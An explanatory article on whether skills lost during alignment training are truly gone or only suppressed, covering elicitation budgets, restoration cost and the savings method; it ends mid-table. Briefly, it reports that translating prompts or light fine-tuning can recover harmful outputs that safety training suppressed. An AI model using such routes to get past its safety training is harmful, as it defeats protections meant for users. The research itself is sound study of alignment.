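# When a capability lost in alignment training counts as lost and when it counts as suppressed

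## What alignment training can do to a skill

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) given the text so far, and it produces a reply by choosing one token after another. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that developers set in stages. In pretraining, by far the longest stage, the model predicts the next token across an enormous collection of text, mostly from the internet, and training adjusts its weights to improve those predictions. Most of a model's skills come from this stage, including ones nobody aimed for, such as translating French or identifying the second-largest age group from a paragraph of census figures.

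Pretraining produces a base model, which is awkward to use. *Post-training* (2025), a draft textbook chapter, gives an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models. A user asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the model responded with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." This is a reasonable continuation of the text, since such requests often come in lists, but it is useless as an answer. Alignment training is the further training that turns the base model into an aligned model, which follows instructions, gives answers people prefer and turns down some requests.

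Some vocabulary will recur. A prompt is the text that a user hands to the model. It can include worked examples, say four questions with their answers before the question that matters. These are in-context examples, and they leave the weights alone: once the prompt is gone, so is their influence. A fine-tuning example may contain exactly the same question and answer, but here the training software uses it to change the weights. It does this in gradient steps. At each step the software measures the model's error on a small batch of examples, works out for every weight which direction of change would reduce that error (the gradient), and moves all the weights slightly that way:

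new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model's weights, so it affects old skills as well as new ones. In experiments on small models, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that a lower learning rate during fine-tuning did less harm to what the model had learned before, but that halving the rate roughly doubled the number of steps needed.

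### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

The classic case of alignment training is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from OpenAI's GPT-3, whose largest version has 175 billion weights, and hired about 40 contractors. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict, token by token, the answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a separate reward model learned to give the preferred answers higher scores. The difference between two scores represented the log-odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. In the last stage, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm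 called PPO adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised model. Training on preferences in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

OpenAI's alignment training took far less compute than pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second) and RLHF took 60, while pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. In its account of the project, OpenAI concluded that such a small amount of training has a limited ability to teach new capabilities. It can still lower a model's scores on capabilities it already has.

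Researchers call this loss of performance an alignment tax. Wiktionary traces the term to an August 2019 talk in which Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The term has since come to cover more than lost performance. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, one of the InstructGPT researchers, separates lost performance from the money and effort that alignment takes and from the delay it causes before release. Lost performance is the tax that shows up on a benchmark, and *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the evaluation score before safety alignment minus the score after.

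For InstructGPT, some of the differences are large. The table shows results for the 175-billion-weight models on four public benchmarks: SQuADv2 (questions about a passage), DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic over a passage), French-to-English translation, and HellaSwag (picking the sensible continuation of a story). Higher scores are better on all four, but the scales differ. SQuADv2 and DROP use F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. Translation uses BLEU, a similar measure for whole sentences, and HellaSwag uses the percentage correct.

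| Benchmark | Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | After RLHF | RLHF with pretraining data mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | none | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 | 4 passages | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | none | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP | 4 passages | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | none | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English | 15 sentence pairs | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
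| HellaSwag | none | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag | 15 paragraphs | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the scores after a repair. During RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues combined each preference update with ordinary next-token prediction on text from GPT-3's original training data, using eight times as many pretraining examples as preference episodes. This returned the SQuADv2 score to GPT-3's level when the prompt included examples, raised HellaSwag above it, and left translation a few points below. Strengthening the penalty on drift instead did not fully restore the scores on their smallest model, even at 100 times the usual value.

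Mixing earlier training data into RLHF prevented most of the drop in skills, but it also produced a different model. The result therefore doesn't show whether the plain RLHF model still had the skills somewhere in its weights.

On DROP, even the repaired model trails GPT-3 by 12 points without worked examples, but with four worked passages in the prompt the same weights come within 2 points. The model that had only supervised fine-tuning improved even more, from 15.8 without examples, far below GPT-3, to 35.9 with them, slightly above it. Examples did not always close the gap. On SQuADv2 the plain RLHF model was 21 points behind GPT-3 without examples and 18 behind with them, and in translation the gap barely changed. So the default score (the score from a plain prompt, with no attempt to bring the skill out) greatly overstated the loss on DROP but only slightly overstated it on SQuADv2 and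 translation.

### Whether the drops still occur

Developers have had years to improve their training methods since InstructGPT. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) tested almost 30 combinations of model and training method on 12 public benchmarks. They compared models question by question, because a model that loses one fact and gains another keeps the same average score. They counted the questions that went from right to wrong, then subtracted the number expected from guessing alone, since two models that both guess on yes-or-no questions would appear to forget a quarter of the material. Instruction tuning led to low or moderate forgetting overall, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge, and to gains in mathematics. Larger models tended to forget less.

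The drops still occur, but they are mostly smaller and more local than one would expect from the continual-learning literature. Harmon and colleagues caution that their count may reflect a failure to elicit (bring out) knowledge that the model still has.

A better default score can also mask losses. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of recent open models on tasks that require using tools over several turns. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the post-trained version of Google's gemma-4-31B did better than the base model on a single attempt. But when each model had 128 attempts at each task, the post-trained model never solved 44.0% of the tasks, compared with 12.4% for the base model, which was helped by a simple system prompt and a more lenient parser for its tool calls.

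A severe drop can take very little training. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) ran DPO on Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, for 180 gradient steps, changing 0.034% of the weights. The training objective included a term meant to keep the preferred answers likely. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting fields from financial filings, 3.5 points at writing structured tool calls, and 30 points at sorting queries into five categories. The baseline was the model after supervised fine-tuning, so these drops isolate the effect of the preference stage. The experiment covers only one small model and three narrow tasks, so it shows that one skill can collapse quickly while another barely changes, but not how common this is.

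### Four causes behind the same drop

Suppose two aligned models started from the same base model, which scored 70% on a test, and both now score 40%. The first declines to answer or answers in a style that the marking program does not accept. In the second, the computation behind the skill has degraded. The alignment tax, measured as the drop in score, is 30 points for both, so it can't be used to tell them apart. But a user could recover the first model's missing points by adding a line to the prompt, and might have to retrain the second to recover its points.

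At least four different things can produce such a drop, and the most trivial is a change in answer format. Partway through Yuan's training run, accuracy on the extraction task appeared to fall to 61.6% because the model had begun to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". When the marking program treated the two as equal, accuracy was 98.8%. Harmon and colleagues found the same problem in models trained heavily on code. Some gave a number where the test required the letter beside it, and others put the answer inside Python code. Exact-match marking counts all of these as failures of knowledge.

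Refusal differs because the model gives no answer at all. Asked on a chemistry test which household cleaners give off a poisonous gas when mixed, a cautious model might decline and score the same zero as a model that had never learned the reaction. InstructGPT was not trained to refuse harmful requests, but it shows a milder version of this. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their own labelling instructions, which rewarded humility, caused this. They also tested one model with two prompts, without changing its weights, which separates reticence from ignorance. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the 175-billion-parameter RLHF model gave answers that were both true and informative 75.2% of the time. When the researchers added an instruction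 to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, that share fell to 58.8%, while the share of true answers, informative or not, rose from 75.5% to 94.4%.

A model may also answer without refusing, in an acceptable format, but do the wrong task. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed that a language model implicitly infers the task from the prompt, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. An InstructGPT sample fits this description, although Ouyang and colleagues do not explain it this way. Given a Swedish prompt for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, the model wrote mostly in English. More than 96% of its fine-tuning data was English. The story would have scored very low on a test of Swedish writing, but that score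 would be weak evidence of how well the model could write Swedish. Kotha and colleagues tested their idea by making prompts look less like the fine-tuning data, which for real models meant translating them into other languages, and recovered abilities that had seemed lost. These included producing harmful content, which safety training had suppressed in chatbots like ChatGPT, so a refusal can also depend on what kind of request the prompt resembles.

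The remaining possibility is that training damages the knowledge itself. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model (2 million weights) on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1000. As it learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. Format probably doesn't explain the collapse, because every problem is a short string that names its task. But the collapse doesn't by itself prove that the old computation is gone.

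The stronger evidence concerns how much a model can store, which the researchers put at typically 2 to 4 bits per weight. They fine-tuned a model with 6 million weights on Spanish after it had already trained on 17,000 tokens of text per weight, which left it nearly full. It could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A comparison model that had seen just 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, provided that the training penalised changes in its predictions on old text. The same penalty failed to protect the nearly full model's English, so overwriting is the natural explanation. It is much less certain whether alignment training overwrites skills in models thousands of times larger.

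In practice, a drop can have more than one of these causes. On Yuan's sorting task, badly formatted outputs spiked during training and then subsided, while wrong answers in the right format kept increasing. A better marking program would have recovered some of the points lost during training, but a real deficit would have remained.

The obvious way to find out whether a skill is lost or suppressed is to try to recover it with a clearer prompt, some worked examples or a little further training. This test needs a limit on how much effort is allowed. If no effort is allowed, a model that writes "1" instead of "Item 1" counts as having lost the ability to read a filing. If any amount is allowed, hardly any skill counts as lost, because enough training can teach it again from nothing.

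## Retention defined by an elicitation budget

An elicitation budget sets that limit. It is a stated amount of some resource (prompts, examples, gradient steps or bits) that a tester may spend on elicitation, whether by prompting the model, sampling from it or training it briefly. Suppose a tester tries every allowed method at one budget, writes down the best score, and then does the same at larger budgets. Plotting the best score against the budget gives the elicitation curve:

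E(b) = the best score that any allowed method reaches from the model at a cost of at most b

The curve starts at the default score when the budget is zero. It never goes down as the budget grows, because a tester with a larger budget can always use only part of it.

The tester also has to decide what score would count as having the skill back. This is the target score, and a natural choice is whatever the base model scored by default. The restoration cost is the smallest budget at which the aligned model gets there:

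R(target) = the smallest b for which E(b) ≥ target

A skill is suppressed at a given budget if the aligned model falls short of the target by default but some method brings it up to the target within that budget. It is lost at that budget if no method tried does so. Both classifications depend on the budget because a skill can be lost at ten examples and suppressed at a hundred with the same model weights.

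### A worked example

In this invented example, a base model scores 70% on each of two skills, X and Y, and 40% on both after alignment training. The target is 70%, and the testers try four budgets, each of which includes everything in the smaller ones. The last row shows a never-trained control, a comparable model that never learned the skill. Its scores indicate how much the examples could have taught by themselves.

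| | Nothing | 10 examples in the prompt | 100 fine-tuning examples | 5,000 fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, X or Y | 70 | 72 | 74 | 80 |
| Aligned model, X | 40 | 62 | 71 | 80 |
| Aligned model, Y | 40 | 42 | 48 | 70 |
| Never-trained control | 5 | 6 | 10 | 55 |

Judged by default scores alone, alignment training had the same effect on X and Y. With no elicitation, only the default score matters, and both count as lost because they are below the target. With ten examples in the prompt, both still count as lost, although X rises to 62% and Y barely changes. With 100 fine-tuning examples, X reaches 71% and counts as suppressed, while Y reaches only 48% and counts as lost. With 5,000 fine-tuning examples, both count as suppressed. The control needs 10,000 examples to reach 70%.

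The smallest tested budget that reached the 70% target is therefore 100 examples for X and 5,000 for Y. Y might have reached 70% at 400 examples, an untested budget, which would make it look much more like X. X also beat the target by only one point, and on a test with 200 questions, a model whose true accuracy was 69% would score 71% or more over a quarter of the time. The curve records the best score from several methods, and the best score is likely to be partly luck, so a careful tester chooses the method on one set of questions and reports its score on another.

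Whether a capability counts as lost or suppressed depends on the skill, the target, the class of methods and the budget, and changing any of these can reverse the verdict. Suppose X and Y were two halves of one benchmark and the developer published only their average, which would rise from 40% to 52%, 59.5% and then 75%. The combined skill would count as lost at 100 examples, and readers could not tell from the average that half of it had come back.

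The target matters just as much. With a target of 60%, X needs only ten examples in the prompt. With a target of 75%, X needs 5,000 examples and Y is lost at every budget in the table. But the base model also needs 5,000 examples to reach 75%, so alignment training did not increase the number X needs at that target. A tester who set the target at 75% and never ran the base model would blame alignment training for a shortfall the base model already had.

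The last two columns don't apply to a customer who can only send prompts to the model. For that customer, X is lost even at the largest budget available, while the company that holds the weights can restore it with 100 fine-tuning examples. The claim "the model has lost X" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the method, the budget and the target score on a particular test, as in "X is suppressed at 100 fine-tuning examples, for a target of 70% on this test."

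### One scale for prompts, examples and weights

The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a language model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which format to use with users. People had argued for it by pointing to how few examples, how few changed weights or how short a prompt it takes to adapt a model, but nobody had a way of comparing these. For example, it is not obvious how to rank a 3,000-word prompt against a single gradient step, though it seems reasonable to rank ten examples in a prompt below 100 fine-tuning examples. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) solves this by counting the bits that someone has to add to the model.

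Their definitions start with a task T, which consists of the possible inputs, the possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a function that scores each answer. For school maths problems the scoring function gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A program's score on the task is its average score over the distribution. The complexity of the task at performance δ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ:

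C(T_δ) = min { length of P : score of P on T ≥ δ }

A program that solves 90% of school maths problems from nothing would presumably be very long, since it has to handle English as well as arithmetic. It could be much shorter if it had a language model to call on. The conditional complexity is the length of the shortest program that reaches δ when it has access to the model's weights θ:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ on T ≥ δ }

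The difference between these is the information that the model holds about the task:

I(T_δ ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to the task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, that is, if some program of at most b bits brings the model to performance δ on the task.

With θ as the aligned model's weights and δ as the target score, the conditional complexity is the number of bits needed to restore the skill to that score. A skill is suppressed at b bits if the aligned model scores below δ by default but is (b, δ)-adaptable. The information I resembles the comparison with a never-trained control, but it compares the model with no model at all, whereas a never-trained control may still be able to use English.

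In the experiments, a program is a Python script plus a file of whatever the script needs. The file contains the prompt for a prompting method, the training examples for a fine-tuning method, or the weights for an adapter. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. Its weights usually take up 16 bits each, so a million of them take up 16 million bits.

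Vergara-Browne and colleagues compress the text in these files using the model itself. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂(p) bits, which is one bit if p is a half and about ten if p is one in a thousand. Examples that resemble what the model would have written therefore take few bits. In fine-tuning, the script decompresses a batch of examples, takes a gradient step, and uses the updated model to decompress the next batch. The same ten examples can compress to different sizes with a base model and its aligned version, because the two give the text different probabilities.

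The bit count leaves out Python libraries and the work of finding the program. For GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, the researchers trained adapters on a set of 395,000 examples but counted only the adapters' weights. A skill could therefore be restored by adding only a few bits to the model, even if finding those bits took many examples, gradient steps or failed attempts. A developer who wants to know whether an outsider could restore a skill needs to know how much of that work it would take as well.

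#### What the measurements found

The researchers tested pretrained versions of three open models: SmolLM3 with 3 billion weights, and Olmo3 with 7 billion and 32 billion. On GSM8K, these models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems by default. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. The shortest programs mostly worked by prompting. If this one did too, 3,704 of its bits were the script and 654 were the prompt. Translation improved similarly, with a 3,992-bit program raising Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 BLEU on English to French.

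Higher scores required much larger programs. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of 1.2 million bits, about the size of one photograph and about 275 times the size needed to reach 72.2%. The largest programs tested did not substantially improve on that score. The most efficient method also changed with program size. Prompts did best at the smallest sizes, fine-tuning on a subset of the data in the middle, and adapters at the largest. A tester who used only one of these methods would get the curve wrong at most budgets.

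Post-training, which is everything done to a model after pretraining, reduced the number of bits needed to elicit the skills in these experiments. Pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and about 25 million on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions such as "use only lowercase". After post-training, using more than about 10,000 bits made little difference. The best scores also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K for SmolLM3. The post-training data included training examples for both benchmarks, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out, so some of the effect may come from direct practice.

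GSM8K and IFEval test skills that the developers wanted, so post-training should shrink the elicitation budget needed to reach them. For a suppressed skill, post-training increases the budget needed, and the same method could measure the increase by comparing the curves before and after. The GSM8K and IFEval results show that one round of post-training can change this budget by a factor of hundreds, so it could plausibly also rise a long way for a skill that the developers ignored or trained against.

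#### Why no single threshold will do

Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole trade-off between budget and target accuracy rather than setting a standard for each, because they see no principled way to decide whether, say, 1,000 bits and 90% accuracy should count as superficial. Their figures for Olmo3-32B support this choice. At a budget of 5,000 bits, the maths skill counts as suppressed for a target of 70%, but they found nothing within that budget that reaches a target of 78%.

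A script that runs the model with no prompt already takes 2,952 bits, so the scale doesn't start at zero. Switching to another programming language changes every length by at most a fixed amount. That amount is negligible for programs of millions of bits, but it could exceed the difference between two short prompts.

At the upper end, a program could store the entire difference between the base model's weights and the aligned model's. Earlier work that Vergara-Browne and colleagues discuss compressed such differences to about one bit per weight with little effect on performance. Applied in reverse, a compressed difference of about 7 billion bits should turn an aligned model with 7 billion weights back into something close to its base model, restoring every skill at once. A useful budget therefore has to be far below one bit per weight, because with much more than that, hardly any of the base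 model's skills could count as lost, however badly alignment training had damaged them.

Other definitions do draw fixed lines. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present if average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline. A capability is latent if prompting or steering (intervening on the model's internal activations as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if it takes explicit training. This definition specifies the class of methods but not the budget. With a baseline of 70%, and going by the prompts in the table, both X in the invented example and the never-trained control would be absent, even though X needs 100 examples and the control needs 10,000.

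*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the probability that a model solves a particular problem within a compute budget. A problem is practically impossible for the model if this probability is below a threshold near zero, and reliably solved if it is above a second, higher threshold. The model solves the problems in between only sometimes. An average score doesn't distinguish these groups. The 62% for X with ten examples could mean that the model always solves the same 62% of the problems and never the rest, or that it solves each problem 62% of the time. Giving it several attempts would help only in the second case.

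### Success proves more than failure

Suppose that testers have restored X with 100 examples and want to conclude that the aligned model had kept it. The argument runs like this:

1. A method that costs b brought the aligned model up to the target.
2. The model got there by using the skill, and not by copying answers from the prompt or taking some other shortcut.
3. A comparable model without the skill gets nowhere near the target at a cost of b.
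4. So most of what the skill requires was already in the aligned model's weights.

A single successful run with budget b shows that the smallest budget that restores the skill is at most b. Concluding that the skill was retained requires more evidence. That evidence is strong for X at 100 examples, because the same examples raised the never-trained control only from 5% to 10%. It is weak for Y at 5,000 examples, because the control reached 55%.

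Now suppose that they have failed to restore Y with 100 examples and want to conclude that it can't be done at that price:

1. Every method that the testers tried at a cost of up to b left the aligned model below the target.
2. No method that they didn't try would have done better.
3. So the restoration cost is greater than b.

The claim about methods that nobody tried is hard to verify. There are more than 10^1300 possible programs of 4,358 bits, and testers run perhaps a few dozen. No general procedure can replace the search, because task complexity generalises Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, and neither can be computed for every case.

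Testers can measure only an upper bound on the elicitation budget needed to restore a capability, because a better method might need less. The definition of "lost" therefore refers to the methods tried. If somebody found ten examples that raised performance on X to 70%, X would move from lost to suppressed at that budget, even though the earlier testers had made no mistake. Sampling noise aside, no later discovery could move a capability from suppressed to lost at the same budget.

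Comparisons are less reliable than single measurements, because the difference between two upper bounds can be higher or lower than the true difference. To measure the information a model holds about maths, for example, Vergara-Browne and colleagues would need the shortest program that does maths without any pretrained model. They have no good way to estimate this, so they report only conditional complexity. Comparing an aligned model with a never-trained control carries the same risk, since a better training recipe might help one much more than the other.

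The researchers also tried to shorten their programs by combining methods. The program would store a few batches of examples and a few numbers that set how strongly each resulting weight update should count in each layer. After extensive experimentation, this did not beat their existing curves. They say they can't tell whether the curves were already close to the true minimum or the idea just didn't work.

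Failure with one class of methods is even weaker evidence that the others would fail. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, and then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. Well before the models could produce these on request, the researchers could get them by intervening on the models' internal representations. A tester who used only ordinary requests during that period would have wrongly concluded that the capability was missing. These were toy image models still being trained, so the experiment doesn't show how often alignment training hides skills in language models.

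Failure to elicit a capability is still evidence that it was lost, and the evidence is stronger when the same methods have worked on something comparable. In the invented example, 100 fine-tuning examples raised X by 31 points and Y by 8 in the same model, so weak methods can't easily explain the result for Y. Y may still need a different kind of prompt or a different learning rate, which can be tested by trying some.

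### What a model would do if it tried

A budget is a practical device, but it might be a poor account of what it means to have a capability. Harding and Sharadin (2024) take up this question as philosophers in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They think most people in machine learning use an "orthodox" analysis: a model can do something if it does it reliably under some background conditions, such as a particular prompt and sampling method. The budget definition is roughly this analysis with a limit on the resources used to set up those conditions.

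Harding and Sharadin object that a model can succeed by coincidence. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without doing any addition. Similarly, a model that has memorised a benchmark's answers succeeds on it reliably but may be unable to solve a new problem of the same kind. An elicitation budget doesn't rule this out, and a large one makes the problem worse because it leaves more room to supply the answers during elicitation.

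Their alternative is a conditional analysis. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. They use "trying" in a thin sense that doesn't require a mind. The model tries to add if aiming at addition is the best explanation of its output. They propose testing this by varying the prompt. The output should change when the variation matters to the task, such as replacing 23 with 24, and stay the same when it doesn't, such as rewording "what is 23 + 34?" as "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model that outputs 57 regardless fails the test, because it still outputs 57 when the sum is 58.

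To evaluate a model this way, a tester runs many questions under several sets of background conditions and discards every output that doesn't count as an attempt. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds in the remaining attempts under at least one set of conditions.

The budget definition and the conditional analysis differ clearly when a model refuses questions. Suppose a model refuses half the questions on a chemistry test and gets 80% of the others right. Its default score is 40%, so with a target of 70% and a budget of zero, the budget definition counts the skill as lost. The conditional analysis counts only the questions the model attempts, so the model scores 80% and has the capability without any elicitation. The risk is that the model attempts only the easy questions. Harding and Sharadin accept this, and warn against making claims about ability in areas where a model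 attempts only a narrow range of questions.

The analysis also distinguishes between methods that an elicitation curve shows only as a higher score. It suggests that worked examples in a prompt partly serve to get the model to attempt the right task. Asking a model to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it is attempting that task. A model that attempts the wrong task, as InstructGPT did when it answered a Swedish prompt in English, needs a different remedy from one that attempts the right task and fails, and the restoration cost alone doesn't show which problem a developer has.

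Harding and Sharadin think that RLHF mostly changes what a model tries to do and leaves its underlying capabilities alone. Their reasons are that RLHF involves few weight updates compared with earlier training, that it penalises large departures from the original model, and that fine-tuning easily undoes it and the right prompts get around it. This is convincing for harmful behaviour such as producing hate speech, their main example, but less convincing as a general rule. Small updates can do a lot of damage, as Yuan's run of 180 gradient steps showed, and a model that writes a well-formed wrong answer may well be trying to get it right. The argument that RLHF is easily undone also depends on how little effort it takes to restore a skill, so somebody has to measure that effort for each skill before drawing the conclusion.

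A model that never tries is a harder case for the conditional analysis. Suppose RLHF worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say that training had removed the ability. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and then the analysis implies that it still has the ability. Harding and Sharadin take a fix from work on human abilities. They require that some action be practically available to the model such that, if it tried that action, it would produce hate speech. They measure practical availability by how likely the model is to output text that counts as the action. Probability comes in degrees, so we again have to decide where to draw a line.

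Defining retention by an elicitation budget makes this case simple, because nobody has to settle what the model would do in a situation that never arises. The skill counts as lost if the budget allows only prompts, however many, but may count as suppressed if it allows 100 fine-tuning examples.

Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as a new model, so on their view a success after 100 fine-tuning examples is strictly a different model's success. They allow that it can be indirect evidence about the original model if the fine-tuning took very little compute compared with the original training. In a footnote, they suggest that the compute needed might be a natural measure of how hard a capability is to elicit, but they leave the idea to future work. The amount of fine-tuning needed to restore a skill is a measure of this kind. It describes how far the aligned model is from a model with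 the skill, which is a fact about the aligned model even if only the fine-tuned model counts as having succeeded.

#### Masks and finks

Philosophers have met similar problems with dispositions such as fragility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), it seems that an object can have a disposition however it actually behaves. A glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile. On the simple analysis, a thing has a disposition if it would give a certain response to a certain stimulus. In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis calls this analysis simple but false, and credits C. B. Martin with refuting it. Abilities are closely linked to dispositions. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017), Vetter and Jaster discuss the view that an ability is a disposition to do something when trying to, and find that it shares some problems with the older conditional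 analysis.

One kind of counterexample is a mask, which blocks the response but leaves the disposition in place. *Teleological Dispositions* explains that poison is disposed to kill but won't kill someone who takes the antidote. Harding and Sharadin apply this idea to a chatbot with a perfect content filter that stops every harmful output before a user sees it. The model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs, but the model and filter together lack it.

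A refusal that comes from alignment training is less clear-cut, because it is in the weights, and philosophers disagree about whether something inside an object can mask its dispositions. A budget avoids this disagreement by measuring the resources needed to remove the obstacle, wherever it is. The company can remove the content filter with almost no effort, but a customer may be unable to remove it, and the verdict should include both facts.

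The other kind of counterexample is a fink, where the test changes the thing being tested. Lewis called a disposition finkish if it "would straight away vanish if put to the test", as *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* quotes him. The standard example is a fragile glass guarded by a sorcerer who would toughen it the moment anyone struck it.

Conversely, a thing can lack a disposition and acquire it when tested. Fine-tuning carries this risk because the examples meant to bring out a skill can also teach it. Y at 5,000 examples may be such a case.

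## What relearning should be compared with

To tell whether 5,000 examples brought Y back or taught it from scratch, we need to know how many examples a model that never had Y needs to learn it. Psychologists have made this kind of comparison since the nineteenth century, because people also relearn material they can no longer recall.

### The savings method

The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory* (1885), tested himself on lists of 13 nonsense syllables. He studied each list until he could recite it twice without a mistake, waited for between 20 minutes and 31 days, and then studied it again to the same standard. If he needed less time than at first, the original learning must have left something behind. He expressed the difference as a share of the original cost:

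savings = (original cost − relearning cost) / original cost

Savings came to 58% after 19 minutes, about a third after a day and about a fifth after a month.

The recorded times included the two final recitations, which take about as long however well someone knows the list. Ebbinghaus estimated them at 85 seconds for a set of eight lists and subtracted this from the original learning time in the denominator. If a set took 1,085 seconds to learn and 585 to relearn, savings would be 500/1,000, or 50%, rather than the uncorrected 46%. A fixed amount included in both times always lowers savings. Measurements on language models include fixed amounts too, such as the bits in a script that contains no prompt, so a savings figure in bits would need the same correction.

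Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*, prove mathematically that savings does not depend on how strongly somebody first encoded the material or how long the learning took. This makes it attractive for comparing easy skills with hard ones. It doesn't help when the original cost is unknown, though, and for a language model it nearly always is. Nobody can say how much of GPT-3's pretraining went into learning French. A tester has to replace the original cost with the cost for a never-trained control:

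savings = 1 − (aligned model's restoration cost / control's cost)

In the invented example, the control needed 10,000 examples, so savings are 99% for X and 50% for Y. The figure for Y is a lower bound because a budget of 400 examples was not tested. If 400 would have been enough, savings for Y would be 96%. Savings are zero for a model that relearns as fast as the control and negative for one that relearns more slowly.

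Even when we know how much training a capability originally took, that amount can be the wrong thing to compare relearning with. In *Two case studies of very long-term retention*, Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues (2021) retested a researcher who had spent 74 hour-long sessions in 1998 and 1999 searching displays for abstract shapes. After 22 years, his average response time began at about the level of his 12th search session. But when he switched to shapes he had never seen, he also did better than he had as a beginner, probably because he had learned how to do the task in general. Subtracting the practice he needed to relearn the old shapes from the practice he originally needed would attribute the whole difference to his memory of those shapes.

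#### Savings without recognition

*A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (Groninger and Groninger, 1980) describes how the psychologist Thomas Nelson got around this problem. People learn to pair numbers with nouns, such as 17 with "doctor" and 44 with "book". When they come back, the experimenter picks out the pairs they have forgotten, shows them some of these again, and shuffles the rest so that 44 might now go with "chair". All the numbers and nouns are familiar, and everyone has had the same practice at learning pairs. If people learn the old pairs faster than the shuffled ones, they must have kept something of the pairing itself. In 1978 Nelson reported this advantage, known as savings, even for pairs that people could neither recall nor recognise.

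Groninger and Groninger suspected that Nelson's recognition test might have been at a disadvantage, because he had trained people by asking them to recall the nouns and had also measured savings by recall. They trained 35 students by recognition instead and brought them back two to four weeks later. This test was biased against finding savings, but they still appeared. After one more look, the students recalled 38.3% of the old pairs that they had failed both to recall and to recognise, and 25.3% of the shuffled ones.

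This 13-point difference is in scores after equal study, while Ebbinghaus measured the difference in study time needed to reach the same score. Researchers call both savings, but the two measures can't be compared directly.

#### Savings in a neural network

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, applied the method to a network with 50 hidden units. The network first learned 16 addition problems involving the number 1, then 16 involving the number 2. After five passes through the second set, it got an average of only 2.8 of the first 16 right. Other researchers had called this kind of loss catastrophic interference and considered it a serious problem for using such networks as models of human learning.

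Hetherington and Seidenberg then trained the network on the ones again, mixed with problems involving the number 3, which it had never seen. Accuracy on the ones went from 12.5% to 97.5% in five passes, but the network performed about as well on the threes over the same passes, so most of the jump can't count as memory of the ones. A statistically significant advantage for the ones became clear only over the first 25 passes. The threes weren't simply harder, because a network trained on both sets from the beginning learned them equally well. The network had therefore kept some memory of the ones, but much less than the speed of its recovery suggests.

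### Four meanings of "from scratch"

For a large language model, at least four models could serve as the never-trained control. The table extends the invented case by treating its control as a model trained on data without the skill, and adds made-up numbers of examples that three other controls would need. X still takes 100 examples to restore and Y still takes 5,000.

| Control | Examples it needs to reach 70% | Savings for X | Savings for Y |
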